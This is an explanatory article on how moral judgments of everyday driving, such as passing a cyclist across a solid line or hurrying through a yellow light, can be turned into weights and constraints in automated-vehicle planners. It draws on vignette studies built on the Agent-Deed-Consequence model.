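# From Moral Judgment to Driving Algorithm: Translating Human Moral Concepts into Programmable Rules for Automated Vehicles

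## From a verdict on driving to a choice of trajectory

In an automated vehicle, software performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. One part of that software, the planner, chooses the vehicle's next movements based on what the system perceives and predicts. People judge those movements in the words they use for human drivers, such as "careless", "considerate" or "justified". The planner compares numbers, so somebody has to decide beforehand which numbers stand for which words. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers work on this translation, which is needed even when no crash is imminent, for ordinary choices such as how closely to follow a bicycle.

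Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put one such choice to 18 experts on automated vehicles. A passenger is riding to work and has an important meeting, and at its current speed the vehicle will arrive on time, in 20 minutes. Then it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed. The road has solid double yellow lines, which no vehicle may cross from either side. No safe passing zone is in view, but the opposite lane is empty.

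The vehicle can follow the cyclist or overtake, and an onlooker could praise or blame either choice. Following looks patient and law-abiding at first, but a minute later, with a queue behind and the cyclist glancing back, it may look timid or even like harassment. Overtaking can look sensible because nobody is coming, or arrogant because the lines may mark a danger that the driver cannot see. The experts also found reasons on both sides.

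The planner has the cyclist's position and speed, which its sensors measure far more precisely than any onlooker could. It also has a destination and a map on which the lines count as a boundary. It has no entry for "timid", and none for the meeting unless somebody made one.

### How a planner picks a trajectory

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into objects with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, for example that a cyclist will probably ride straight on but might swerve around a pothole. Planning then produces a trajectory, which specifies the vehicle's intended position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds.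 A control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

Many planners carry out the planning step by sampling, which means that they generate a large number of candidate trajectories and compare them. The procedure in *RACP* (2024), a paper on planning under risk, is a common one. The planner picks a spread of end states, combining speeds (hold, accelerate, yield) with positions (keep the lane, change lane, nudge sideways), and draws a trajectory to each. It discards every candidate that breaks a constraint, a condition that a trajectory must meet whatever its other merits. Out go the candidates that the vehicle could not physically drive and those that would hit something. A cost function *J* then gives each remaining trajectory τ a number, and the planner selects the lowest:

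τ\* = arg min *J*(τ)

The planner in *Waypoints Matter* (Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra, 2026) generated 4,000 candidate trajectories per decision along a 60-metre stretch of road. With evenly spaced target points, an average of only 400 to 711 candidates were valid, depending on the spacing, so most were eliminated before any weighing began.

It therefore matters a great deal whether an engineer writes the double yellow line as a constraint or as a cost. As a constraint, it eliminates every overtaking trajectory, and the empty lane makes no difference. As a cost, it counts against overtaking but can lose to other considerations. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, took the second course when they simulated almost the same scene. Their planner searches a graph of short movements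 for the path with the lowest cost:

*J* = *w*₁ · length + *w*₂ · smoothness + *w*₃ · obstacle clearance + *w*₄ · traffic rule

Each *w* is a weight, a number that sets how much one consideration counts against the others. For normal driving, the researchers set *w*₄ so high that the planner treated the far side of the road much like an obstacle. The simulated car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds. The formula has no term for patience; the car stayed back because the planned path ran ahead in the lane and the controller braked whenever the gap closed.

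In a second run, the researchers added a supervising program that scored how well the driving served the driver, the cyclist and the road authority. After 11.5 seconds, the driver's score fell below a set limit, which triggered a new plan. The car overtook and arrived after 18 seconds.

A single weight can decide whether the vehicle overtakes. Suppose that a cost function adds one point for each second of travel and *w* points for each second across the line, and that passing the cyclist takes four seconds on the wrong side. Following would total 35 points and overtaking 18 + 4*w*. The vehicle would overtake whenever *w* was below 4.25, so the engineer who set *w* would decide the question on which the onlookers disagreed.

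The vehicle also replans continually. It drives only the first stretch of a trajectory before the planner computes a new one from fresh sensor readings, so if a car appears in the opposite lane, the vehicle can abandon an overtaking manoeuvre that looked best a moment earlier.

Many current systems learn some or all of these steps from data. Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such "end-to-end" systems often keep recognisable intermediate stages, which developers train together to improve the final plan. The robotaxi company Waymo mixes the approaches. One learned model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and the company trains its driving software in simulation with rewards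 and penalties, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. People still choose whose driving to imitate, what to reward and which limits to enforce, and they translate words into numbers through these choices instead of through a hand-written formula.

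### Measuring what the words mean

A moral judgment is a person's verdict on how acceptable some conduct is. To use such verdicts, an engineer needs an operationalisation, which defines a concept by a procedure that measures or computes it. The procedure usually relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a concept nobody can measure directly. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) describes the operationalisation of high-level values as an unsolved problem, and gives following distance as an example of an everyday setting that affects both safety and fairness.

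The cyclist simulation uses several proxies. Suryana and colleagues let the cyclist's comfort decline once the car has spent five seconds within 8 metres. They also use time to represent the driver's impatience, with a score that starts to fall after ten seconds within 12 metres of the bicycle. They based these thresholds on studies of real cyclists and drivers, and present the formulas as adjustable.

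Whether the scores measure comfort and impatience is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. The driver's score measures time spent close behind a bicycle, which often accompanies delay but is different from it. The clock runs only within 12 metres, so a car that stayed 13 metres back for the entire trip would keep a perfect score, even though its passenger would be just as late for the meeting. Better thresholds would not fix this, because the problem is what the formula counts.

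### Four mismatches

Even a good proxy has to bridge some differences between how people judge and how planners work, including a difference in timing. People often judge a manoeuvre once they know how it ended. Passing the cyclist looks reasonable if the vehicle gets back into its lane without incident, but reckless if a motorcycle comes around the bend and has to brake hard, even though the planner had the same information in both cases. Philosophers call this moral luck, and an engineer who fits a planner to after-the-fact verdicts is partly fitting it to luck. A planner has only probabilities to work with, and *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) warns that principles people accept for cases with certain outcomes may not extend to uncertain ones.

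Motives and character pose a different difficulty. A driver who overtakes to take pressure off a nervous cyclist seems better than one who does it in anger, even if both cars trace the same path. Some psychological accounts include this difference, such as the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, in which evaluation of the actor is one of three components of moral judgment. A planner has weights but no motives or character to evaluate. In their interview study, Suryana and colleagues avoid the problem by defining "reasons" as considerations that justify an action, leaving aside what moved the agent. That definition is enough for asking whether overtaking was right, but it gives an engineer little help with verdicts that depend on what kind of driver the onlooker imagines.

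The vagueness of ordinary words is another difficulty. "Slow down" is clear advice to a person, but Himmelreich notes that its meaning depends on whether a car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are in that neighbourhood at that hour. The law sometimes specifies a number. Britain's Highway Code, in its chapter *Using the road*, bans overtaking across double white lines when the nearer line is solid, but refers drivers to Rule 129 for exceptions. That rule, in the government's *Lines and lane markings on the road*, allows a driver to cross "if necessary, provided the road is clear" to overtake a bicycle going at 10 mph or less.

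In the running example, the vehicle is twice as fast as the bicycle. Under this rule, overtaking could be lawful in Britain with the vehicle at 20 mph and the bicycle at 10 mph. It would be unlawful at 24 mph and 12 mph, though few onlookers would see a moral difference. "Clear" also has to be defined as a distance. A car at 20 mph takes nearly seven seconds to gain 30 metres on a bicycle at 10 mph. In that time the car covers 60 metres, and an oncoming car at 30 mph covers 90. The road would have to be empty for 150 metres, plus a safety margin that somebody has to choose.

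People also accept exceptions that nobody has listed. Rule 129 lists exceptions for stationary vehicles, bicycles, horses and road maintenance vehicles. Few people would blame a driver for crossing the line to get around a fallen branch, but software that treated the list as complete would wait behind it. Engineers can add branches and other obstacles, but they can't be sure the list will ever be complete. A general escape clause, like the supervising program in the simulation, can be too general. It can prompt the planner to reconsider the rule because a driver has waited too long, but a long wait is little indication of whether this is a good place to pass. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds miss much of what human drivers take into account, such as visibility in hilly terrain.

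### Why everyday driving

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a public and academic debate long dominated by accident scenarios, particularly "trolley cases". In these cases, a collision is unavoidable, but the vehicle can choose who is harmed, and the result of each choice is certain. Large surveys have asked the public whom the vehicle should spare.

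Himmelreich doubts that the first two conditions often hold together. A vehicle whose systems have failed probably cannot choose, and one whose systems work can often avoid the collision. At low speed there may be time to choose, but the harms are unequal, because a pedestrian might die where a passenger would only be injured. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the vehicle may no longer be controllable. He presents this as a worry, not a proof, because it depends on how vehicles actually fail. He also rejects the easier argument that trolley cases are too rare to matter, since even rare events happen over enough miles and the software will respond to them in some way.

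His stronger case is for the moral weight of ordinary driving, and it has two parts. The first is that a programmer must specify a precise policy for approaching a crosswalk, while a human driver does it by feel and never has to state one. Himmelreich cites evidence that drivers' yielding differs between places and tends to discriminate by age, race and income, which is a reason not to copy human drivers instead of stating a policy. Pedestrians may also behave differently towards an automated vehicle, for example by stepping out because they expect it to stop, and a planner based on records of human driving would not be prepared for that.

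Ordinary driving also involves conflicts between values that a crash dilemma leaves out. Braking harder before a crosswalk with poor visibility makes pedestrians safer and slows traffic. Himmelreich considers whether a passenger who is late for a meeting should be able to pay to get there faster. He also describes a perverse incentive in American liability law. Damages depend partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer that wanted the same liability risk everywhere would have its vehicles drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones.

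His second argument is about scale. How one person passes a cyclist makes little difference to anyone else, but a planner's settings apply to every vehicle that runs it. Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. If a vehicle came upon a slow cyclist and a solid line once every thousand miles (an invented rate), a fleet with that mileage would have faced the choice 200,000 times, and the same few weights would have determined the result each time.

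## How judgments of everyday driving are measured

An engineer who wants those weights to reflect people's judgments of driving has to measure the judgments numerically. Few people could say how many points a broken rule should count against a good outcome, so researchers describe something a driver did and ask participants how acceptable it was. They then change one detail of the story for other participants. If the ratings also change, the detail probably mattered.

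A group around the philosopher Veljko Dubljević at North Carolina State University has applied this method to ordinary driving. Their work is based on the ADC model, whose three components are who acted, what they did and how it turned out. Each component has a positive or negative valence. The first comes from virtue ethics, which focuses on character, the second from deontology, which focuses on duties and rules, and the third from consequentialism, which focuses on outcomes.

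### Eight versions of one story

*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of the model on traffic. In one of its two stories, a parent who is late driving a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or accelerates to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. The story has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, called vignettes, and the design is factorial because it covers every combination of parent, action and outcome.

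The other story follows a man driving his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. Depending on the version, he has been compassionate or resentful towards a stray dog, he obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and he delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

Each participant read one randomly chosen version of each story and rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 ("not at all acceptable") to 10 ("completely acceptable"). They gave one rating for themselves and one for society, and the researchers averaged the two because they were closely correlated. The effect of each component is then a subtraction. For the deed, it is:

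effect of keeping the rule = mean rating of the four versions where the driver keeps it − mean rating of the four where the driver breaks it

Both sets of four contain the same mix of good and bad drivers and outcomes, so those influences cancel out. A participant who sees only one version of a story also can't tell which details the researchers are varying.

The final sample was 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, most of them in North America. Pflanzer and colleagues chose philosophers, who tend to hold definite moral theories, to test whether a person's theory changes their judgment. Following the rule raised the rating by 2.73 points, a good driver rather than a bad one raised it by about 2.1, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08.

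A statistical model that combined the three components with the raters' moral leanings explained about 49% of the variation in ratings of the yellow-light story, but only about 8% for the pet story, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers suspected that the pet story had failed to convey the three components, so they dropped it and repeated the analysis on the yellow-light story alone. All three components still mattered, but rule-keeping, the deed component, no longer had a clear lead. It accounted for 12% of the variation, compared with 15% for character and 4% for outcome.

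Pflanzer and colleagues discarded the pet story after seeing the results, which left them with a single story. Discarding a story that doesn't work is reasonable, and they describe the second analysis as exploratory. But the pet story may have worked as written, and people may have judged it by something the model leaves out, such as how urgently the cat needed a vet. If so, the poor fit is a finding about the model, and an engineer should want to know how often it happens, because a planner has to act in every situation, including those where the three components explain little of people's judgments.

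### The same drive in text and on film

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with other groups and with video. For their first study, they wrote to nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. After removing incomplete, uniform and suspected bot responses, they kept those of 457 ethicists. Of these ethicists, 231 read slightly adapted versions of the two stories, and 226 watched computer-generated clips of the same events on their own screens.

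The second study used 146 students with no formal background in moral philosophy. They sat in groups of up to 25 in a room where eight projectors filled a 360-degree screen, and entered their ratings on tablets. Each student watched 15 clips drawn from five stories. Besides the yellow light and the cat, the stories involved a man who meets a cow on the road while driving his pregnant wife to hospital, a woman who must yield to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road, and a fire marshal managing a riot.

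The table shows how many points each component added to the mean rating in the 2025 and 2026 studies. The students' figures come from their personal ratings, which Cecchini and colleagues analysed separately from their social ratings because the two differed.

| Component | Philosophers, text (2025) | Ethicists, text (2026) | Ethicists, video (2026) | Students, 360-degree room (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
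| Good driver instead of bad | about +2.1 | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Rule kept instead of broken | +2.73 | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| Good outcome instead of bad | +1.08 | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

Good character raised the ratings in every group, and in both video formats it was by far the largest effect. The effect of rule-keeping was much less stable. Ethicists who watched the clips preferred drivers who kept the rule by 1.66 points, while those who read the stories preferred drivers who broke it by 1.37 points. Pooling the two groups nearly cancelled these effects, leaving a difference of 0.14 points. A Bayesian comparison, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, therefore favoured "no overall effect of the rule" by about 13 to 1, even though the rule affected ratings in both groups.

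Cecchini and colleagues did not expect readers to prefer rule-breakers and say they have no compelling explanation. They suggest that the violation may have stood out less in the text than the driver's character and the outcome. Readers may also have considered it minor or justified, or the text may have left them free to imagine circumstances that made it reasonable. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the violation or thought the rule legitimate. For example, a participant who believed that drivers may enter a junction on yellow would not have seen a violation.

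All three suggestions concern what happens when people read, so they should also apply to the 2025 philosophers, who read nearly the same texts but preferred rule-keepers by 2.73 points. The two groups of readers therefore differ by 4.1 points, while the readers and viewers in the 2026 study differ by only 3.0. Format alone cannot explain this. The studies also differed in their samples (philosophy departments in 2025, bioethics authors in 2026) and some of their wording, but neither tested whether those differences matter. An engineer who relied on the 2025 ratings would program the planner to avoid hurrying through a yellow light, while one who relied on the 2026 text ratings would do the opposite.

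Outcomes showed the reverse pattern. A collision lowered ratings by almost two points in text but made no detectable difference on video. This also surprised the researchers, since a crash should be more striking on screen than on paper. In earlier studies of crash dilemmas, immersive formats either made people more concerned with outcomes or made no significant difference. In *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of that research, Pucci and Gagliardi warn that results from different methods are often hard to compare because the methods frame questions and collect answers differently.

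The students' results fit the model best, since all three components had the expected effect. But the researchers left out two of the eight combinations, the one where all three components were good and the one where all three were bad. In the remaining six, a good driver keeps the rule in one version out of three, and a bad driver keeps it in two out of three. The statistical analysis can correct for this imbalance if the components' effects are additive. In the 2025 study they were not quite additive, because the value of a good deed or outcome depended partly on who the driver was.

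### What goes into a rating

The driver's character had the most consistent effect, but the studies conveyed it through extreme cases. The clips of the bad driver opened with the driver abusing a child in one story and being cruel to a stray dog in the other. Participants then had to consider all the circumstances and rate what the driver "did in the situation", which could reasonably include the abuse. The effect that the researchers attribute to character may therefore partly reflect disapproval of a deed much worse than the driving.

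Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that such strong cues may have made character look more important than rules or outcomes, and they propose subtler ones, such as driving style. Testing driving style would also make the studies more relevant to automated vehicles, because a planner can leave a cyclist more room or brake more gently but has no home life for people to judge. The effect of character is the most stable result in this research, but it will remain the hardest for engineers to use until someone tests those subtler cues.

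Moral luck can affect the outcome ratings, because both studies told participants how the drive ended. In the 2025 data, a bad outcome lowered the average rating from 7.2 to 5.1 for a good driver, but only from 4.2 to 3.4 for a bad driver. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that participants should ideally judge each decision by its expected consequences.

The size of the effect is clearer in an experiment that resembles the cyclist example. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), gave 152 people in Britain nine stories in which a vehicle crosses solid double white lines, for example to overtake a cyclist, get around a stopped tow truck or avoid a pedestrian who has stepped into the road. The researchers treat crossing the lines as always illegal, although Rule 129 makes exceptions for slow bicycles and stationary vehicles.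 For half the participants, every story ended in a collision that caused minor injuries, such as one with a car reversing out of a driveway, while for the other half the vehicle narrowly avoided the collision.

Participants rated how much blame the human or automated driver deserved, from 0 to 10. The average was 5.49 after a collision and 2.90 after a near miss, though the decision to cross the line was the same. When another 129 people read the stories with a broken line, which a vehicle may lawfully cross, the averages were 3.92 and 2.15. Luck may not explain the whole gap, because participants were also told that staying in the lane would have turned out better, after a collision, or worse, after a near miss. This gave the near-miss group an extra reason to think the manoeuvre was justified.

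Collecting a rating before the story ends can reduce the influence of luck. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) asked participants to rate permissibility in crash dilemmas both before and after they saw the outcome. A study with a yellow-light vignette could do the same, or it could end the story at the junction and state the probability of a collision. An engineer could compare those ratings directly with the probabilities that a planner uses.

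Participants in the two ADC studies were also judging someone else's driving. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that observers tend to attribute a stranger's mistakes to ability, while the people who make them blame the difficulty of the task. People driving the car might therefore give more weight to the late hour and the empty road. The researchers defend this choice because other road users, the public and regulators will also judge automated vehicles as observers. This is a good reason to collect observers' judgments, but it doesn't account for those of passengers.

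Who the onlookers are also matters. The 2025 study was in English and drew mainly on North Americans, and Cecchini and colleagues describe their samples as mostly Western, educated and from rich countries. They did not record whether participants held a driving licence, how often they drove or how well they knew the local rules, all of which could affect how serious ignoring a stop sign seems.

### Whether ethicists of different schools agree

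Both studies report that people with different moral theories judged the driving similarly, and the researchers draw broad conclusions from this. Pflanzer and colleagues write of a "potential universal core" in moral evaluation of traffic. In NC State's press release *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?* (2025), Dubljević says that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" and that the findings can therefore be generalised. If that were right, engineers could build on these ratings without first settling which moral theory is correct.

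The evidence is that the 2025 study found no statistically significant moderation effects, which are differences in how much a component counts depending on a person's moral theory. There would be moderation if, for example, a broken rule lowered a driver's score more among deontologists than among utilitarians. But the study may have been too small to detect such differences. It had only 37 deontologists, which is fewer than five on average for each of the eight versions of a story.

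The way the study sorted people into schools is also open to doubt. Participants rated how much various considerations mattered to them, such as whether someone has good intentions, respects obligations or causes suffering. A clustering program then divided them into three groups by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 58% of the sample, was labelled "virtue ethics". Yet its members gave more weight to rules and duties than the group labelled deontologists did (5.47 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale), and more weight to happiness and suffering than the utilitarians did (5.93 against 5.53). They may simply have thought that everything on the list was important, in which case the comparison between schools partly measured how readily people agree with survey items.

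The 2026 study of ethicists is a better test because a different sorting method produced three groups of nearly equal size (149 deontologists, 146 virtue ethicists and 142 consequentialists). Again, no significant moderation appeared, which makes a large difference between schools less likely, although the questionnaire's division into three theories fit the answers only to a limited extent. For other null results in the study, the researchers ran Bayesian comparisons, which can show whether the data support "no effect" or are merely inconclusive, but they report none for this one.

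Among the students, the analysis favoured the model without moderation by about 63 to 1. This is the strongest evidence that people with different leanings respond to the vignettes in the same pattern, though it doesn't cover ethicists. In the same analysis, however, the groups differed significantly in how acceptable they found the driving overall, so they could still disagree about whether a given drive was acceptable.

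Students with deontological leanings rated the rule-breaking clips 0.39 points higher than the rule-keeping ones, which seems to contradict deontology. The missing combinations may explain this, because only one of the three rule-keeping types of clip had a good driver and only one had a good outcome, while two of the three rule-breaking types had a good driver and two had a good outcome. Based on the effects measured for the students as a whole, the rule-keeping clips would gain 0.88 points for the rule and lose a third of 3.27 and a third of 0.73 for the other two components. They would therefore be rated about 0.45 points lower, even by someone who thinks that drivers should keep the rules.

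The missing moderation effects suggest that a person's moral theory does little to predict that person's verdict on a driver. This conclusion is narrower than the one in the press release, and it does not mean that people agree. Pflanzer and colleagues found more variation within the schools than between them, and about half the variation in the yellow-light ratings remained unexplained. An engineer also cannot use the ethicists' agreement to choose between the text and the video results. Even if deontologists and consequentialists responded alike in each format, readers and viewers would still disagree about whether following the rule made the driver's conduct better or worse.

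### When the driver is a machine

Every driver in the ADC studies was human, so an engineer who applies the ratings to automated vehicles has to assume that people would judge a machine's driving the same way. The engineer also has to assume that passengers and pedestrians would judge it alike. Research on both assumptions began with crash dilemmas.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of people in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy a car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties, though participants still thought the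 second more moral. The researchers call this a social dilemma because each person wants a car that protects its passengers but would like others to ride in cars that minimise casualties.

A law that required every car to minimise casualties would remove that temptation, but participants did not want one. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation could lead to more deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer vehicles. They add that the public debate had only just begun and that these attitudes might change.

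The surveys described situations in which someone was certain to die, so the figures do not apply to a yellow light or a slow bicycle, where a passenger usually loses only a few minutes. But they show that moral approval poorly predicts what people would choose for themselves. If the same is true of ordinary driving, an engineer who relies on onlookers' ratings could design a car that drives more patiently than its passengers would accept.

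One of the surveys also compared human drivers with algorithms. Its 376 participants rated self-sacrifice about equally moral for both, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of people, though on average they did not favour requiring it of either.

Later experiments found larger differences. In two experiments on crash dilemmas by Dong and colleagues, with 254 and 269 participants in China, people preferred to leave the decision to a human driver. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, used more ordinary hazards, such as a child running out between parked cars. They told half of their 206 participants that an experienced driver was driving and the other half that an advanced computer system was, each with an impeccable safety record.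 In five of six scenarios, participants blamed the computer more for the same events. The gap appeared only when the car collided with something, so moral luck seems to count more heavily against a machine.

In the sixth scenario, passengers who had just got off a bus stepped into the road from in front of it, and participants blamed the human driver more than the computer. The researchers suspected that people expect a human driver to see this coming, but expect a computer to react better to sudden events. They tested this idea on 200 more people by varying the warning signs. In one story, a pedestrian at the kerb either faced the road or had their back to it before stepping out. As predicted, participants blamed the computer more when the warning signs were weak and the human more when they were strong, though the effect was small.

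Newer experiments on white lines also examine legality. Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and trusted them less, for crossing solid double lines. When the line was broken and crossing was lawful, people blamed the automated vehicle more only in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped out. In less urgent cases, such as overtaking a cyclist, there was no significant difference in blame. The researchers suggest that in an emergency people take the decision to swerve for granted and judge how well the vehicle carried it out, expecting more skill from a machine. In less urgent cases, they suggest, people judge whether the vehicle should have crossed at all.

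*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found no double standard in its first two studies. The paper presented cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each contributed to a harmful outcome. Participants in those two studies blamed whichever one had violated a norm, whether human or machine. The cases involved two independent agents, so participants could compare them directly, while each participant in the white-line experiments saw only human drivers or only automated ones. That might explain the different results, but it has not been tested directly.

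An engineer therefore can't convert ratings of human drivers into ratings of automated vehicles by subtracting a fixed penalty. The penalty might be close to zero for a lawful pass around a cyclist, but it would be larger if the same pass crossed a solid line. Beside a stopped bus, people might be more forgiving of an automated vehicle than of a human driver.

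## Turning driver, deed and outcome into numbers

Dubljević and Eric Racine published the ADC model in 2014 to explain why people with no training in ethics make moral judgments that resemble those of the main ethical theories. The model also covers cases where its three components conflict. NC State gives the example of a nurse who lies to a demanding patient to treat someone in more urgent need. The lie counts against the nurse, but most people accept it because of the nurse's reason for telling it.

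In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević (2020) writes such cases as formulas. A positive agent (A+), a negative deed (D−) and a positive consequence (C+) give a positive moral judgment (MJ+). The formula doesn't show how the positives outweigh the negative, and the group's papers differ on whether they do. *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, which Dubljević co-wrote in 2023, describes a judgment as negative if "some or all" of the components are negative, which would make the nurse's lie wrong.

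For an engineer, this is the choice between coding the solid line as a constraint, which the vehicle must not violate, and as a penalty, which other factors can outweigh. The group's proposals for vehicles mostly weigh the components against one another, which makes the line a penalty.

### What the components become in a vehicle

In a 2020 paper, Dubljević responds to the objection that a computer cannot understand duties or intentions. He accepts that nobody can program them, but proposes "functional equivalents" that only have to play the same part in a decision. For the deed, vehicles already have software that follows traffic law. For the consequence, a vehicle could limit the number of people hurt in a collision.

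For the agent, he proposed evaluating other road users. Every vehicle would carry a transponder, a device that broadcasts a signal, like those armed forces use to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The system would label law-abiding road users as friends and those causing serious harm as enemies, and would have separate labels for unknown and malfunctioning vehicles.

His main example is an attack in which five people drive a truck into pedestrians. A car programmed only to minimise deaths might hit one pedestrian to avoid a crash that would kill the five attackers. A car based on the ADC model would register what the truck was doing and would not count the attackers' lives as outweighing a pedestrian's.

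He also describes a truck that has broken down on a country road with a no-passing line. He argues that utilitarian vehicles would queue behind it forever because no lives are in danger, while vehicles using the ADC model could cross the line once the truck signalled a malfunction. This is a little unfair to utilitarianism, since a utilitarian vehicle that counted delay as a harm would also go around. A malfunction signal would not help with the cyclist, because a slow bicycle is working normally.

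In *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (2025), Cecchini and Dubljević apply the model to the vehicle's own driving. They identify driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk as the main components of moral judgment in traffic, and suggest separate ethical settings for each. The table compares the two proposals with what the vignettes described.

| Component | In the vignettes | 2020 proposal | 2025 proposal |
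|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A human driver's character | Whether another road user is law-abiding, dangerous or broken down | The vehicle's driving style |
| Deed | The driver keeps or breaks a traffic rule | The vehicle obeys traffic law | The vehicle's compliance with traffic rules |
| Consequence | A safe arrival or a minor accident | The number of people hurt in a collision | How the vehicle distributes risk |

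The deed means nearly the same thing throughout, but the meaning of the agent changes completely. A weight that researchers measured by describing an abusive parent may therefore be of little use in deciding how much a vehicle's braking should count.

### Scoring the cyclist case

*Morality on the road* proposes giving each component a value from 0 to 1 and a weight. The simplest formula that fits this description is a weighted sum:

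*J* = *w*A · *A* + *w*D · *D* + *w*C · *C*

Here 1 is the best score, so the planner would choose the trajectory with the highest *J*. An engineer would reverse the sign of *J* to use it in a planner that minimises a cost function.

Suppose that the vehicle can either follow the cyclist closely or overtake across the solid line, leaving plenty of room. The scores below are invented for illustration:

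| Trajectory | Driving style (*A*) | Rule compliance (*D*) | Consequences (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow closely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Overtake | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Following the cyclist scores lower on style because it pressures them. It also scores slightly lower on consequences, assuming that the empty lane makes overtaking fairly safe and that the delay matters somewhat.

The effects measured in the ADC studies can serve as weights, because each is the number of points that a driver gained when one component changed from bad (0) to good (1). With the effects measured among the students in the 360-degree room, following would score 3.27 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.7 = 3.03, and overtaking would score 3.27 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0 + 0.73 × 0.8 = 3.20. The same calculation for all four groups gives:

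| Source of the weights | Follow closely | Overtake | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text (2025) | 4.54 | 2.54 | Follow |
| Ethicists, text (2026) | 0.54 | 2.42 | Overtake |
| Ethicists, video (2026) | 3.61 | 3.08 | Follow |
| Students, 360-degree room (2026) | 3.03 | 3.20 | Overtake |

The four sets of weights split two to two on what the vehicle should do. The ethicists who read text preferred rule-breakers, so their weight for the rule is negative. A planner that used this weight would gain 1.37 points by crossing the line even on an empty road. No engineer would install it, which suggests that someone has to judge the measurements before a vehicle uses them.

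The result also depends on which trajectories the planner considers. Following from further back might raise the style score to 0.8 and leave the other scores unchanged. Following would then beat overtaking with every set of weights except the negative one. For the students, its overall score would rise from 3.03 to 4.01.

All these sums treat a style score of 0.8 as worth exactly eight tenths of a perfect one. The studies could not test this because they included no drivers between good and bad.

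### Whether the effects add up

A weighted sum also assumes that keeping a rule is worth the same number of points whoever is driving. *Morality on the road* reports average ratings for the yellow-light story that make it possible to check:

| | Rule broken | Rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bad driver | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Good driver | 4.59 | 7.77 |

Bad drivers who broke the rule scored 2.87 on average. Keeping the rule alone added 1.80 points, and being a good driver alone added 1.72. If the effects were additive, a good driver who kept the rule would score 2.87 + 1.80 + 1.72 = 6.39. The actual average was 7.77, which is 1.38 points higher. Statisticians call this extra effect of combining good character with good conduct an interaction.

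Adding an interaction term to the formula makes it match all four averages, with good and bad outcomes averaged together:

*J* = 2.87 + 1.72*A* + 1.80*D* + 1.38*A* · *D*

Keeping the rule is now worth 1.80 + 1.38*A* points, which ranges from 1.80 for the worst driver to 3.18 for the best. A planner with fixed weights has to use one value for everyone, and the best compromise is the average, 2.49. If the best driver could gain 2.8 points on the other components by crossing the line, the planner would cross, because 2.8 is more than 2.49, but the philosophers would take off 3.18 points for the broken rule and rate the driver lower overall. If the worst driver could gain 2.1 points by crossing, the planner would stay in its lane, although the philosophers would take off only 1.80 points and rate crossing higher.

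This problem looks small by some measures. A weighted sum fitted to all four averages would miss each by only about 0.35 points, and the interaction accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings. The interaction may also come partly from the rating scale. A bad driver who breaks the rule already scores 2.87 on a scale that starts at 1, which leaves little room for a further fault to lower the rating.

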